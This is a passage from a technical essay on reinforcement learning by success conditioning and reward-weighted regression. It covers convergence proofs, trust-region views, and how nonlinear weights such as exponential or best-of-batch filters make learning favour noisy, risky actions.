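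For the commuter, this check predicts a relative improvement of 21%, but the true figure is 18%. The prediction is a first-order estimate that assumes the new policy visits each state as often as the old one did, but the new policy reaches the station less often. The identity holds only for an exact refit. A badly trained network can move far from the old policy without improving on it, and Russo leaves open how well the check works in large-scale training.

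### A trust region that sets its own radius

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and its widely used approximation, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also improve a policy with a first-order estimate. The estimate becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one, so these methods look for the policy with the highest estimated improvement within a limited distance of the old policy. This distance is the radius of the trust region, and the user normally chooses it.

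Russo proves that success conditioning solves a problem of this kind exactly. The refitted policy has the highest estimated improvement among all policies that are no further from the old one than it is, measured by chi-squared divergence weighted by the states in successful runs. The estimate multiplies the relative change in each action's probability by the action's relative advantage, (Q − V)/V, and averages the products. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for changes of a given overall size, this average is largest when the changes are proportional to the advantages, and refitting makes them equal.

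The theorem establishes that the refit moves in the best direction for a step of its size, with size measured by chi-squared. The radius is the average action-influence, so nobody has to choose it. But this is just the distance that the refit moves. The theorem does not show that the distance is a good one, and with Russo's two nearly equal actions it is far too short.

The choice of divergence affects which policy changes count as small. TRPO limits KL(π‖π′), which becomes infinite if the new policy π′ drops an action that the old policy π sometimes took, so a policy that was random in some state must stay random there. The chi-squared divergence is only 1 when the new policy drops one of two equally likely actions. A refit can therefore concentrate on a single action if the old policy took it often.

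By contrast, the chi-squared limit tightly restricts how much probability the new policy can add to a rare action. Mirror descent policy optimization, another relative of TRPO, limits KL(π′‖π), which also restricts such increases, but less severely. Suppose the old policy takes an action once in 10,000 times and both limits are 0.25. The new policy could take the action 4.8% of the time under the KL limit, but only 0.5% of the time under the chi-squared limit. Russo shows that as the old probability δ shrinks, the highest permitted probability shrinks like 1/log(1/δ) under the KL limit and like √δ under the chi-squared limit.

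Because Q cannot exceed 1 in the update formula, one refit can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V. For example, if a policy succeeds 40% of the time (V = 0.4) and takes a perfect action once in 10,000 times, the refitted policy takes that action only 2.5 times in 10,000.

Russo concludes that exact success conditioning is conservative and fails only by hardly changing the policy. This applies when success is defined as what the learner actually wants. Conditioning on a stricter standard, such as the commuter's half-hour rule, can still make the true average worse.

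### Planning with a random stopping time

Toussaint and Storkey (2006) reached the same update in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* while working on planning, where the transition and reward probabilities are already known. They wanted to use EM, which maximizes a likelihood, but the likelihood of a series of observations is usually a product, while a return is a sum of rewards. Exponential weights like Levine's turn the sum into a product but also introduce a preference for risk.

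Toussaint and Storkey keep the sum by making the length of the run random. Imagine drawing a stopping time T with probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, following the policy up to step T, and ignoring every reward except the last. That last reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the probability of a single event called success. Its overall probability is

P(success) = Σ (1 − γ) · γᵀ · E[r_T] = (1 − γ) · V,

where the sum runs over all stopping times. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a policy earns 0.5 immediately, 1 two steps later and nothing else. Its discounted return is 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. A random run stops at step 0 with probability 0.1 and at step 2 with probability 0.081, so the probability of success is 0.05 + 0.081 = 0.131, a tenth of the return. The policy that makes success most likely is therefore the one with the highest discounted return.

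Earlier planners of this type fixed the length of the run in advance. Toussaint and Storkey discuss a 2003 method by Attias that conditions on reaching a goal at a chosen time and picks the most probable actions. They note that such a plan does not, in general, maximize expected reward.

With discounting, the random stopping time makes the refitted policy a conditional distribution even when rewards are spread over a run. It is the distribution of the old policy's actions given success at a random final step. Brun and Sun, by contrast, write that the refitted policy is no longer a conditional distribution when rewards are spread out in this way. Because each imagined run ends with its only reward, an action receives credit only for rewards that come with it or after it. Štrupl and colleagues use this same weighting.

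The E-step calculates forwards to find the probability of being in each state after t steps, and backwards to find the expected reward exactly τ steps after each state. Because the backward results depend only on the number of steps left, one pass in each direction is enough for every stopping time. Averaging the backward results over stopping times gives the value function, up to the factor 1 − γ, so the E-step includes an ordinary evaluation of the policy. Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006) work through the M-step in full in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*. The dynamics appear only in terms that do not involve the new policy, and the new action probabilities are proportional to π(a|s) · Q(s,a).

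Toussaint and Storkey also propose a greedy M-step, which gives all the probability in each state to the action with the highest Q. This is the improvement step of policy iteration, a classical planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the best action in every state. With exact calculations, greedy EM produces the same sequence of policies as policy iteration. Toussaint and colleagues explain that applying the exact M-step repeatedly, without recalculating Q, makes the policy converge to the greedy choice.

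In the commuter's problem, the first greedy step chooses to drive when at home and to walk when at the station, which raises the success rate from 43% to 50%. Recalculating Q then shows that the train succeeds 60% of the time, so the second greedy step switches to it and reaches the best policy. Five exact refits raise the success rate to only 55.5%.

However, the greedy method relies on knowing the probabilities. After its first step the commuter drives every day, so a diary would contain no train mornings to show that the train is now the better choice. Under the exact update, the policy keeps taking every action that has some chance of success, so new runs still supply the information needed to estimate Q. Brun and Sun count this as an advantage of the exact update.

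Toussaint and Storkey tested the greedy version on a maze with 100 by 100 cells, in which hitting a wall ended the attempt and one move in five went in a random direction. This version found the same policies as standard planning methods in all the states that mattered, with far fewer evaluations of the transition probabilities. It needed fewer because the forward calculation identifies the states a run can reach from the given starting point, so the planner can skip the rest. Toussaint and Storkey caution against making too much of this advantage, since one could add a similar forward calculation to the standard methods.

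EM is more useful when the planner cannot see the whole state. Toussaint and colleagues gave an agent a small internal memory and used EM to learn both what to remember and how to act. In a maze, for example, the agent learned to count the aisles it had passed. When they wrote the 2006 report, they knew of no greedy M-step for partially observed problems, so the planner had to use the slower, exact one. *Expectation maximisation methods for solving (PO)MDPs and optimal control problems* (Toussaint, Storkey and colleagues, 2011) later presented the EM approach as a way to apply general inference techniques to planning.

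## Whether the rounds reach the best policy

After five refits, the commuter with two decisions is on time on 55.5% of mornings, against 60% under the best policy. The success rate never falls and cannot exceed 60%, so it must approach some limit. But this doesn't show that the limit is 60%, because a rate can rise at every refit and still level off at 56%.

Refitting could get stuck at several policies. If a policy always takes the same action in a state, Q equals V there and the update changes nothing. The commuter's two decisions allow four deterministic policies, and a refit changes none of them, although only one is the best. Sharing parameters between decisions can create more such policies. Ghosh and colleagues show that refitting leaves a policy unchanged wherever the slope of expected return is zero, as happened at p = 0.25 to the learner with one shared probability.

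To prove that refitting reaches the best policy, one therefore has to show that a policy that starts with some randomness cannot drift towards one of the bad ones. The commuter's first refit looked like such a drift because it cut the train's share from 50% to 42%.

### Why a worse action cannot win

Štrupl and colleagues gave the first proof that the rounds reach an optimal policy, for policies that can set their action probabilities separately in every state. V and Q never fall from one refit to the next and cannot exceed a fixed maximum, so they converge to limits, written V_L and Q_L.

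The next step compares two actions, a and b, in the same state. A refit multiplies each action's probability by its Q and divides by the same V, so V cancels from the ratio. After n refits,

πₙ(a|s) / πₙ(b|s) = [π₀(a|s) / π₀(b|s)] · [Q₀(s,a) / Q₀(s,b)] · … · [Qₙ₋₁(s,a) / Qₙ₋₁(s,b)].

Suppose a has a lower limit than b. From some round onwards, every new factor is smaller than some fixed number α below 1, so the ratio shrinks at least as fast as αⁿ. Earlier rounds may have favoured a, but they only multiply the ratio by a fixed amount, so it still tends to zero. For example, the commuter's first refit multiplied the odds of taking the train by 0.72, but later factors approach 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so repeated refits eventually more than reverse that drop.

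All the probability in a state therefore ends up on the actions with the highest limiting Q, and the state's value becomes the Q of its best action:

V_L(s) = maxₐ Q_L(s,a)

This is Bellman's optimality equation. With discounting, its only solution across all the states is the value of the best policy. In the commuter's case, the station has a value of 1, because walking always succeeds. Home must then be worth the larger of 0.5 and 0.6, which rules out levelling off at 56%. If several actions tie for best, the policy may keep shifting probability among them, but this doesn't change the return.

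The proof requires strictly positive rewards and a starting policy that gives every action some probability in every state. It also assumes exact values of V and Q and no function approximation, so the policy isn't limited to what, for example, a neural network can represent. Under these assumptions, the proof covers continuous states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles and motor forces.

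Štrupl and colleagues tested the update on a small maze with four rooms. The agent started in the upper left corner and had to reach the lower right. Entering the goal earned 1 and every other move earned 0.001, which kept all rewards positive. Before each refit, they calculated reliable values of V and Q separately. The values, averaged over 100 random starting policies, approached the optimal ones smoothly. They designed the test to meet the theorem's assumptions, so it illustrates the theorem but shows little about how refitting behaves when V and Q are estimated from a limited number of runs.

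### Only actions that the starting policy takes

Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning converges. Brun and Sun have since proved that it does for problems with finitely many states and actions. The limit is the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes.

Their theorem holds under the same conditions as their proof that no value falls, whether rewards arrive during a run or only at the end. It therefore covers zero rewards and undiscounted problems, for which Štrupl and colleagues had only outlined an extension of their own convergence proof. One condition is that every state has a positive value under the starting policy. One can treat states where success is impossible as the end of the run, but refitting then never improves the policy in those states.

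If the starting policy never takes some action in one state, the best choice in another state can change. Suppose the commuter's starting policy is to toss a coin at home between driving and taking the train, but always to wait for the bus at the station. The train then succeeds on only 12% of mornings, so the best available policy is to drive every day, and the refits converge to a success rate of 50%. If the starting policy includes walking from the station even one time in a million, the theorem implies that the refits converge to 60%. The table shows how they reach that rate.

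| Refits so far | Probability of train | Probability of walking from station | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 31.0% |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 90.7% | 50.0% |
| 40 | 0.15% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 60 | 5.3% | 100% | 50.5% |
| 80 | 68.4% | 100% | 56.8% |
| 100 | 98.8% | 100% | 59.9% |

During the first refits, taking the train usually means waiting for the bus, so the commuter becomes less likely to take the train and more likely to take the car. By the tenth refit, the commuter takes the train about once in 150,000 mornings. The exact update doesn't depend on how often the policy visits a state, so walking has still become the usual choice at the station by then. From then on, the odds of taking the train grow by up to a fifth per refit, and at the 76th the train becomes the more likely choice.

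Between the tenth and the fiftieth refit, the success rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Someone watching only the success rate would probably conclude that refitting had finished. With real diaries, they would very likely be right, because a diary of ordinary length would contain no train mornings and the next refit would permanently remove the train from the policy.

### How fast a single decision converges

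With only one decision, each action's Q is its average reward, which never changes. If there are two actions, every refit multiplies the odds of the better one by the ratio of its average reward to the other's. The table shows how many refits it takes to get from an even split to 99% on the better action.

| Average rewards | Factor per refit | Refits to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
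| 1 and 2/3 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 11 and 10⅔ | 1.031 | 150 |
| 0.505 and 0.495 | 1.020 | 230 |

The rewards 11 and 10⅔ are the 1 and 2/3 from the row above with 10 added to each. The better action is still better by 1/3, but learning takes over 12 times as long. This is because the effect of a refit depends on the ratio of the rewards, and adding a constant brings that ratio closer to 1. Štrupl and colleagues point out that this kind of shift also moves the α in their proof closer to 1, but they still allow only linear changes to the rewards because a nonlinear change can alter which policy is best.

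In long discounted problems, even a small shift in the reward can slow learning considerably. If γ is 0.9, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 10 to every Q. The shift must also add the same total to every run. In an undiscounted maze where each step gives a reward of −1 and there are no other rewards, adding 1 per step would give the shortest and longest routes the same score.

Subtracting a constant from the rewards would speed up learning, but often this isn't possible. The averages of 1 and 2/3 come from an example by Štrupl and colleagues, in which the worse action gives a reward of 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so subtracting any positive constant would give the runs with a reward of 0 a negative weight.

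The last row is Russo's pair of nearly equal actions. Brun and Sun give a general bound for problems like this one, with rewards between 0 and 1. If D is the starting probability of the best action and E is the best average reward divided by the second best, the policy's expected reward is within ε of the best after

log[(1 − D) / (D · ε)] / log E

refits. A policy that takes the better action 99% of the time earns 0.0001 less than the best, and for that ε the formula gives 461 refits, twice the true number. The proof replaces the difference between the two rewards, which is 0.01 here, with its largest possible value of 1. Using the true difference brings the formula down to 231.

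This bound grows without limit as the two actions' rewards get closer. Brun and Sun therefore prove a second bound, log(1/D)/ε, which does not depend on the second-best reward. This is possible because a policy loses little reward by mixing two actions with nearly equal rewards. If the best action starts with a probability of one in a million, the policy's expected reward is within 0.01 of the best possible after at most 1,382 refits, whatever the other actions' rewards are.

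With finitely many actions, the gap to the best policy eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per refit. Štrupl and colleagues show that this can fail when actions are continuous. In their example, an action is any number between 0 and 1, the reward is that number plus 1, and the starting policy chooses uniformly. The gap is 0.17 after ten refits and 0.02 after a hundred, so the total number of refits must about double to halve the gap. Progress is slow because some actions are arbitrarily close to the best one in reward, and refitting lowers their probability very slowly.

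### The same equation in evolution

Hinton's comparison of the relative payoff procedure with natural selection is exact for a single decision. Biologists model selection with the replicator equation, which *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) gives in discrete time as

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness.

Replacing shares with action probabilities, fitness with Q and mean fitness with V turns the replicator equation into the refit. Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), both noted that Bayes' rule has the same form. The replicator equation is more general, because a type's fitness may depend on how common the other types are. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) warns against concluding too much from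 this shared form, since many processes involve proportional growth without being a kind of inference.

*The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) analyses another version, a simplified model of honeybees choosing a nest site. Each scout inspects a site and then dances for it in proportion to the quality it found. Other bees adopt the first site they see advertised. No bee compares sites, but in a very large swarm the share of bees favouring each site changes by π(Q − V)/V per round, which is exactly the change a refit makes. In simulations with ten sites, swarms of 500 scouts followed the equation closely and settled on the best site. Much smaller swarms often settled on a worse one, because once a site loses all its scouts, no bee is left to advertise it.

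The equation can also settle on a mixture. Soma and colleagues also simulated foragers at two sites that became less rewarding as they filled up. About 80% of the population settled at the site that coped better with crowding, at which point both sites were equally rewarding. Similarly, when a refitted policy makes several decisions, the Q of an action depends on the rest of the policy, but the exact update never lowers any Q. A mixture can therefore last only among actions that are equally good and better than all the others.

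### Delays that multiply

When decisions follow one another, the linear rate that Štrupl and colleagues proved begins only once every Q is close to its limit, and they didn't establish how many refits that takes. In the rare-walking example, the success rate took most of the hundred refits to come near 60%.

Brun and Sun bound the whole process for discounted problems. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of refits needed to come within ε of the best is at most a constant times (1/ε)^p. If γ is not too small, the exponent is

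p = 1 − log[4γ / (Φ²(1 − γ))] / log[(1 + γ)/2].

Φ measures how good the starting policy's actions are. Each state has a highest Q under that policy, and Φ is the lowest of these values. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 0.5, p is about 98, so the theorem's upper bound on the refits needed to come within 0.1 of the best policy is more than 10⁹⁸. Even the best choice of a tunable parameter in the proof lowers the exponent only to about 66. The theorem therefore guarantees that refitting converges to the best policy, but not at a useful speed.

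The exponent is so large because the proof divides the refits into blocks that get longer and longer. Each block accomplishes as much as one step of value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly sets every state's value to that of its best action. Wrong actions may have become more probable during the earlier blocks, so each block has to be long enough to reverse those gains. In this example, the proof needs 45 blocks, each about a hundred times as long as the one before.

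Real delays can build up in a similar way, though nothing suggests that they are usually this bad. In the rare-walking example, walking overtook waiting at the ninth refit, but the train did not recover what it had lost until the 76th. An earlier decision that depended on taking the train could be delayed even longer. Brun and Sun stress that their rates are worst-case upper bounds, which they suspect are loose. For example, the exponent approaches 1 as γ approaches zero, but their direct analysis of a single decision gives a much faster, logarithmic rate. They do not show that any problem is as slow as the bound allows.

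### Whether slowness is useful

Standard planning methods need far fewer steps than reward-weighted regression. At γ = 0.9, value iteration brings its estimates within 0.1 of the best values in 22 steps. Policy iteration also reaches the best policy, and according to *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), it often converges very quickly in practice. For a single decision with known rewards, one step is enough.

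Brun and Sun accept that refitting is comparatively slow but argue that this can be an advantage. The action probabilities never change drastically, and the policy stays random, so new runs keep providing information that policy iteration would lose. TRPO and PPO also limit how much the policy changes and keep it random, but they need tuning.

This defence is only partly convincing, because the speed of a refit depends on things unrelated to risk. Adding 10 to both rewards increases the number of refits from 12 to 150, although the learner knows as much as before and faces the same risk of getting worse. With Russo's two actions, the learner can already tell which is better from the exact averages in the first round, so the other 229 rounds don't protect it from anything.

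Steady improvement doesn't require slowness either. One can multiply each action's probability by a power of Q instead of Q itself. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) describes this family, which runs from the ordinary update at a power of 1 to the greedy choice as the power grows without limit. A power of 10 would cut Russo's 230 rounds to 23. If Q is exact and each state has its own probabilities, every such step still improves the policy, because any weight that increases with Q moves probability towards better actions. (Raising each run's own return to a power is different, because that also rewards luck.)

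A cautious update is easier to justify when the learner cannot see the whole state. In the planning problems of *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012), the greedy step could make the policy worse. An update partway between ordinary EM and the greedy step still improved the policy most of the time and converged faster than ordinary EM.

Some fast methods also keep the policy random. *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent* (2023) proves that a method related to TRPO, with adaptive step sizes, can remove a tenth of the remaining gap per round when γ is 0.9. In its common KL form, this method multiplies probabilities by an exponential of Q, so it never drops an action completely. Refitting still has a practical advantage unrelated to its speed, because it needs only runs and their rewards, whereas this method needs an estimate of Q.

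Keeping every action's probability above zero may also help less than Brun and Sun suggest. After ten refits in the rare-walking example, the train is already the better choice and its probability is still above zero, but the commuter takes it on only about one morning in 150,000. On average, the commuter would wait roughly 400 years to try it once.

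## Which objective the rounds maximize

In the proofs so far, each run's weight is its reward. Many practical methods use another function of the return. Some, for example, keep only the best tenth of the runs, and others exponentiate the returns, which Levine notes is sometimes done only to make every weight positive. Repeated refitting then still raises some objective in every round, but that objective may not be the expected return.

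### The expected weight

Let w be the weight function, so that a run with return R counts w(R) times in the refit. The average weight under a policy is

J_w(π) = Σ p(τ) · w(R(τ)).

Dayan and Hinton's proof needs only non-negative rewards. It therefore still holds if w(R(τ)) replaces R(τ) on every line, and its conclusion becomes J_w(π′) ≥ J_w(π). The convergence results carry over too, if one treats w(R) as a single reward at the end of the run and lets the policy take account of the rewards so far. (A learner that is just short of a threshold may need to act differently from one that has already passed it.)

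If w is linear and increasing, such as w(R) = R + 5, the policy with the highest expected weight also has the highest expected return. If w is 1 for returns of at least c and 0 otherwise, the rounds maximize the probability of reaching c, and how far a return is above or below c makes no difference. If w(R) = exp(R/T), where T is the temperature, the rounds maximize the average of exp(R/T), and the highest returns contribute most to that average.

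To compare the exponential objective with the expected return, one can take its logarithm and multiply by T. This doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives

T · log E[exp(R/T)] = E[R] + Var(R)/(2T) + …

The remaining terms are small if T is large compared with the spread of returns. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the same expansion with β in place of 1/T. The objective is risk-seeking because it increases with the variance of returns as well as with their average, and the variance counts for more at lower temperatures. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) explains that an exponential utility can favour either low or high variance, depending on the sign of its parameter, but weights of exp(R/T) always favour high variance.

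Even when the learner samples from the real environment, refitting can favour an action that usually fails. New runs show how often each outcome happens, but the refit multiplies those frequencies by the weight w. If an action's rare successes have a large enough weight, the action becomes more probable in every round, however many of its failures the learner has seen.

### A sure thing and a gamble

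Štrupl and colleagues give a simple example, using the rewards from the previous section. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2/3, so the best policy always takes the first action.

If the weight is 3 to the power of the reward, the sure thing has a weight of 3. The gamble has a weight of 9 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 11/3. Each refit therefore multiplies the odds of gambling by 11/9. The table starts from even odds, where the average reward is 0.83.

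| Weight of a run | Sure thing after 1 refit | Sure thing after 10 refits | Average pay after 10 refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward R | 60% | 98% | 0.99 |
| 1 if R is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 75% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 3 to the power of R | 45% | 12% | 0.71 |
| 1 if R is at least 2, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

With the exponential weight, ten refits put 88% of the policy's probability on the gamble. The expected weight rises with every refit, from 3.33 to 3.59, while the average reward falls from 0.83 to 0.71. With the threshold of 2, a single refit permanently removes the sure thing from the policy.

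The exponential weight here corresponds to a temperature T of 0.91. With x = exp(1/T), the gamble's average weight exceeds the sure thing's by (x − 1)(x − 2)/3. The gamble therefore wins if x is above 2, which means T is below about 1.44. When x is exactly 2, the two weights are equal and the policy never moves. The expansion into mean and variance gives a switch at 1.33, which is quite close.

A high temperature avoids the mistake but slows learning. Weighting by the reward itself takes 12 refits to put 99% probability on the sure thing. Exponential weights take 79 refits at the fastest temperature, about 2.9, and 160 at a temperature of 10. A temperature that avoids the mistake on one problem may also fail to avoid it on another. If the gamble paid 20 one time in 30, its average reward would still be 2/3, but at a temperature of about 2.9 its average weight would be 35, compared with 1.4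 for the sure thing.

### When changing the reward is harmless

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted to apply Dayan and Hinton's method to robot arms. Their reward was the negative of a cost that could grow without limit, so no added constant could make every reward positive. They needed a nonlinear transformation that would leave the best policy unchanged, and concluded that it should be strictly monotonic and non-negative, with a constant integral from zero to infinity. They chose the weight τ · exp(−τ · cost), where τ is 1/T.

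The sure thing and the gamble show that these conditions are not enough. Let the cost be 2 minus the pay, so that the sure thing costs 1 and the gamble costs 0 or 2. This conversion matters because a positive weight that increases with pay cannot have a finite integral up to infinity. If τ is the natural logarithm of 3, Peters and Schaal's weight is proportional to 3 to the power of the pay, and the rounds end with the policy choosing the gamble. Štrupl and colleagues therefore reject the claim.

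Peters and Schaal also adapted the temperature during learning, setting it after each round to the weighted average cost. In an example with one state variable and one action variable, this made learning four times as fast and helped it avoid local optima. In the gambling example, however, the weighted average cost is never more than 4/3, which is below 1.44, so the gamble becomes more likely in every refit from the second onwards, whatever the starting temperature. Adding 1 to every cost shouldn't affect the choice, but it raises the temperature. With 1 added, learning that starts from even odds and a temperature of 0.91 ends on the sure thing.

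The claim holds if rewards are deterministic and the policy is unrestricted. Each action then has a single return, and any strictly increasing weight function preserves the order of the returns. In Peters and Schaal's application, the reward was a fixed function of the motor command, so reward noise could not distort the result.

For sequential decisions, the dynamics must also be deterministic, and the transformation must apply to the whole return, not to each reward separately. Suppose one route gives rewards of 2 and then 2, while another gives 3 and then 0. The first has the higher total, 4 against 3. But if each reward r is replaced by 3 to the power r, the first route scores 9 + 9 = 18 and the second scores 27 + 1 = 28.

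The policy must be unrestricted because a policy that can't distinguish between situations faces a gamble even when nothing is random. Suppose three situations are equally common and look the same to the learner. One action gives a reward of 1 in all three, and the other gives 2 in one situation and 0 in the other two. The second action then amounts to a one-in-three chance of 2, so the learner faces the same choice as between the sure thing and the gamble.

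Some random rewards are also harmless. If only two returns are possible, such as success and failure, every increasing weight is effectively linear, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The commuter's on-time rule therefore avoids this problem. Any increasing weight also gives the right answer if the better action is at least as likely as the others to reach every possible level of return, as when the same random noise affects every action equally.

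### Choosing what counts as success

A filter can still maximize expected return if it keeps runs at random, each with a probability equal to its return scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Russo does this with the lottery from the proof of improvement, in which that probability is the run's chance of counting as a success. In the gambling example, the scaled returns are half the pay, so the filter keeps about 25 of 50 runs with the sure thing, and the 17 or so of 50 gambles that win. The ratio is 3 to 2, the same as the ratio of the average pays. Weighting each run by its return gives the same update on average, with less noise, so the lottery is mainly useful for analysis.

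Russo calls any other criterion a proxy reward, and gives an exact formula for its effect. Suppose the learner makes one new decision and then returns to the old policy. In each state,

gain with the proxy / gain with the true reward = √(proxy influence / true influence) × alignment.

Influence is the action-influence introduced earlier, so its square root is the standard deviation of the actions' values divided by their mean. Alignment is the correlation between the actions' true values and their values under the proxy. A proxy that separates the actions more sharply can therefore speed up learning, but it does more harm if the alignment is negative.

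In the gambling example, the square root of the influence is 0.2 for the true reward, 0.5 for a threshold of 1, and 1 for a threshold of 2. A threshold of 1 ranks the actions correctly, so its alignment is 1 and the average pay rises by 0.083, which is 2.5 times the 0.033 gained with the true reward. A threshold of 2 reverses the ranking, so its alignment is −1 and the average pay falls by 0.167.

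Russo's problem with 100 actions shows what happens between these extremes. One action is reliable, with an average reward of 0.9. The other 99 are volatile and average 0.5, and some of them produce extreme rewards more often than others. The starting policy chooses uniformly and averages 0.504. One refit weighted by the reward raises this to 0.507, and repeated refits lead to the reliable action. The table gives the corresponding figures for three thresholds, calculated from Russo's distributions.

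| Threshold | Reliable action passes | Volatile actions pass, on average | Most volatile action passes | Average reward after 1 refit | Average reward in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 92% | 30% | 35% | 0.512 | 0.9 |
| 0.96 | 18% | 13% | 21% | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 7% | 14% | 0.501 | 0.5 |

As described earlier, the lowest threshold helps and the highest hurts. At 0.96, the first refit improves the average reward because the reliable action passes the threshold more often than a typical volatile one. But the most volatile action passes more often still, so the policy eventually settles on it and the average falls to 0.5. An improvement in the first round therefore doesn't show that further rounds will lead to a good policy. Russo's formula applies to one refit at a time, while the final policy depends on which action has the highest expected weight.

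### Keeping the best of a batch

Many filters keep a fixed share of the runs instead of using a fixed threshold. A run's weight then depends on the other runs' rewards, so the objective changes as the policy does. Suppose the learner in the gambling example repeatedly draws a batch of runs and keeps the best one, breaking ties at random. With batches of two or three, repeated refitting converges to the sure thing. With four, it converges to a mixture that gambles 72% of the time. With five or more, it converges to the gamble, because a large batch usually contains a win.

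In *Follow the Winners*, De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) studied filters of this kind for training language models. They define the risk offset of a noisy return as the certain return that would receive the same weight, minus the noisy return's average. For exponential weights at a temperature of 1 and normally distributed returns, the offset is half the variance, so it has no upper limit. A filter that keeps the best K of C runs has a limited offset, because adding noise only moves the equivalent certain return towards the filter's typical cut-off. Noise therefore helps actions whose average is below the cut-off and hurts those above it. Keeping a smaller share of the runs raises the cut-off.

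They tested this on a choice between a good action that averages 10 and a distractor that averages 0 but varies far more. Exponential weights collapsed onto the distractor fastest. The ranking filter withstood more noise but eventually chose almost at random, because a sufficiently noisy distractor beats the good action about half the time. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers, failed in the same way at lower noise levels.

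Policies trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), another common method for language models, kept choosing the good action provided the researchers lowered the learning rate as the noise grew. GRPO weights each attempt by its return minus the average return of a group of attempts at the same task. This weight is linear in the return, so the method is risk-neutral. But about half the weights are typically negative, so Dayan and Hinton's bound does not apply.

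In another of de Vries and colleagues' tests, some extremely large rewards made GRPO unstable, but the ranking filter kept working. However, when they trained language models on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and kept the best three of every five runs, the success rate peaked at around 40% and then collapsed. When fewer than three runs succeeded, the filter also kept failed runs, which the model then imitated. Keeping only the best one or two avoided this and performed about as well as GRPO.

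### Advantage-weighted regression

Advantage-weighted regression (Peng et al., 2019) uses exponential weights but first subtracts a predicted return from the observed one. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) describes the method as a cycle of collecting data and fitting two models. One predicts the expected return V(s) from each state. The other is the policy, which imitates recorded actions with weights exp(A/T), where the advantage A is the return after the action minus V(s). The data come from a mixture of recent policies, so here π stands for that mixture.

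The method's derivation looks for the policy with the highest expected advantage, minus T times its KL divergence from π. The solution is

π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)] / T),

where ∝ means that one divides by the sum over actions to make the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation averages over the states that the old policies visited, so it assumes that the new policy will not visit very different ones. It also uses Q, which is an average.

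A recorded run contains only one return, G, which includes whatever luck followed the action. If the learner uses G in the weight, an exact fit gives

π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · E[exp(G/T) | s,a].

V(s) drops out because it is the same for every action in the state, so subtracting it does not remove the preference for lucky actions. In the gambling example at a temperature of 0.91, each refit using Q multiplies the odds of the sure thing by 1.44. With sampled returns, each refit instead multiplies the odds of the gamble by 1.22, the same as without the subtraction.

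Subtracting V(s) does help with another kind of luck, which is where a run starts. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) points out that weighting runs by their returns can favour those that started in a state with a high expected return. As with the states in successful runs, this matters only if the fit is approximate. Subtracting the expected return from each run's starting state reduces the imbalance.

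Some of the luck in a sampled return comes from the policy's own later choices. When the commuter with two decisions sets out for the train, the result depends on whether the trains are running and on a coin toss at the station between walking and waiting for the bus. Exponential weights favour the train for both kinds of variation. The coin toss does little lasting harm, since the commuter can learn to walk every time and get the lucky result reliably, but learning can't make the trains run more often. Exponentiating sampled returns is therefore much safer in deterministic environments, and good results in simulators with deterministic physics are weak evidence of how the method would perform in noisy environments.

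The obvious remedy is to average before exponentiating. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* and maximum a posteriori policy optimisation both calculate their weights from estimated Q-values. But the estimates can be wrong, and learning them requires a second model, which de Vries and colleagues wanted to avoid because of the memory it needs.

*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) demonstrates the attraction to noise directly, using a method designed to maximize an exponential objective. The experimenters trained agents to balance a pendulum on a cart and added noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to the reward whenever the cart was to the right of a certain point. With β = 1, the agent preferred the noisy region, and with β = −1 it avoided it. Both agents still earned high average returns, since the noise didn't change the average reward. But at β = 1 the noise adds 0.5 per step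 to the objective, so an agent that maximized it would accept a loss of up to 0.5 in average reward per step to stay in that region.

In finance, such a preference can encourage borrowing to make larger bets. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) trained investment policies with positive, zero and negative values of β, and says the negative values kept the learned portfolios only weakly leveraged.

A preference for high returns can still be useful during learning. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) gives an example in which a policy with one parameter p has an expected return of 1.5p² − 2p + 1. A learner that follows the slope upward from any p above 2/3 ends at p = 1 with a return of 0.5, although p = 0 gives 1. Making the learner more risk-seeking or more risk-averse may help it escape such a local optimum, but the paper cautions that risk-seeking does not generally improve the expected return.

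De Vries and colleagues argue that their ranking filter's preference for actions with variable returns encourages the learner to find out more when the variation comes from not yet knowing enough about its situation. When the variation is irreducible noise, though, this preference moves the end point away from the policy with the highest average return. They therefore advise against both their own method and DPO in environments with a lot of such noise.

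## Limited policies and finite samples

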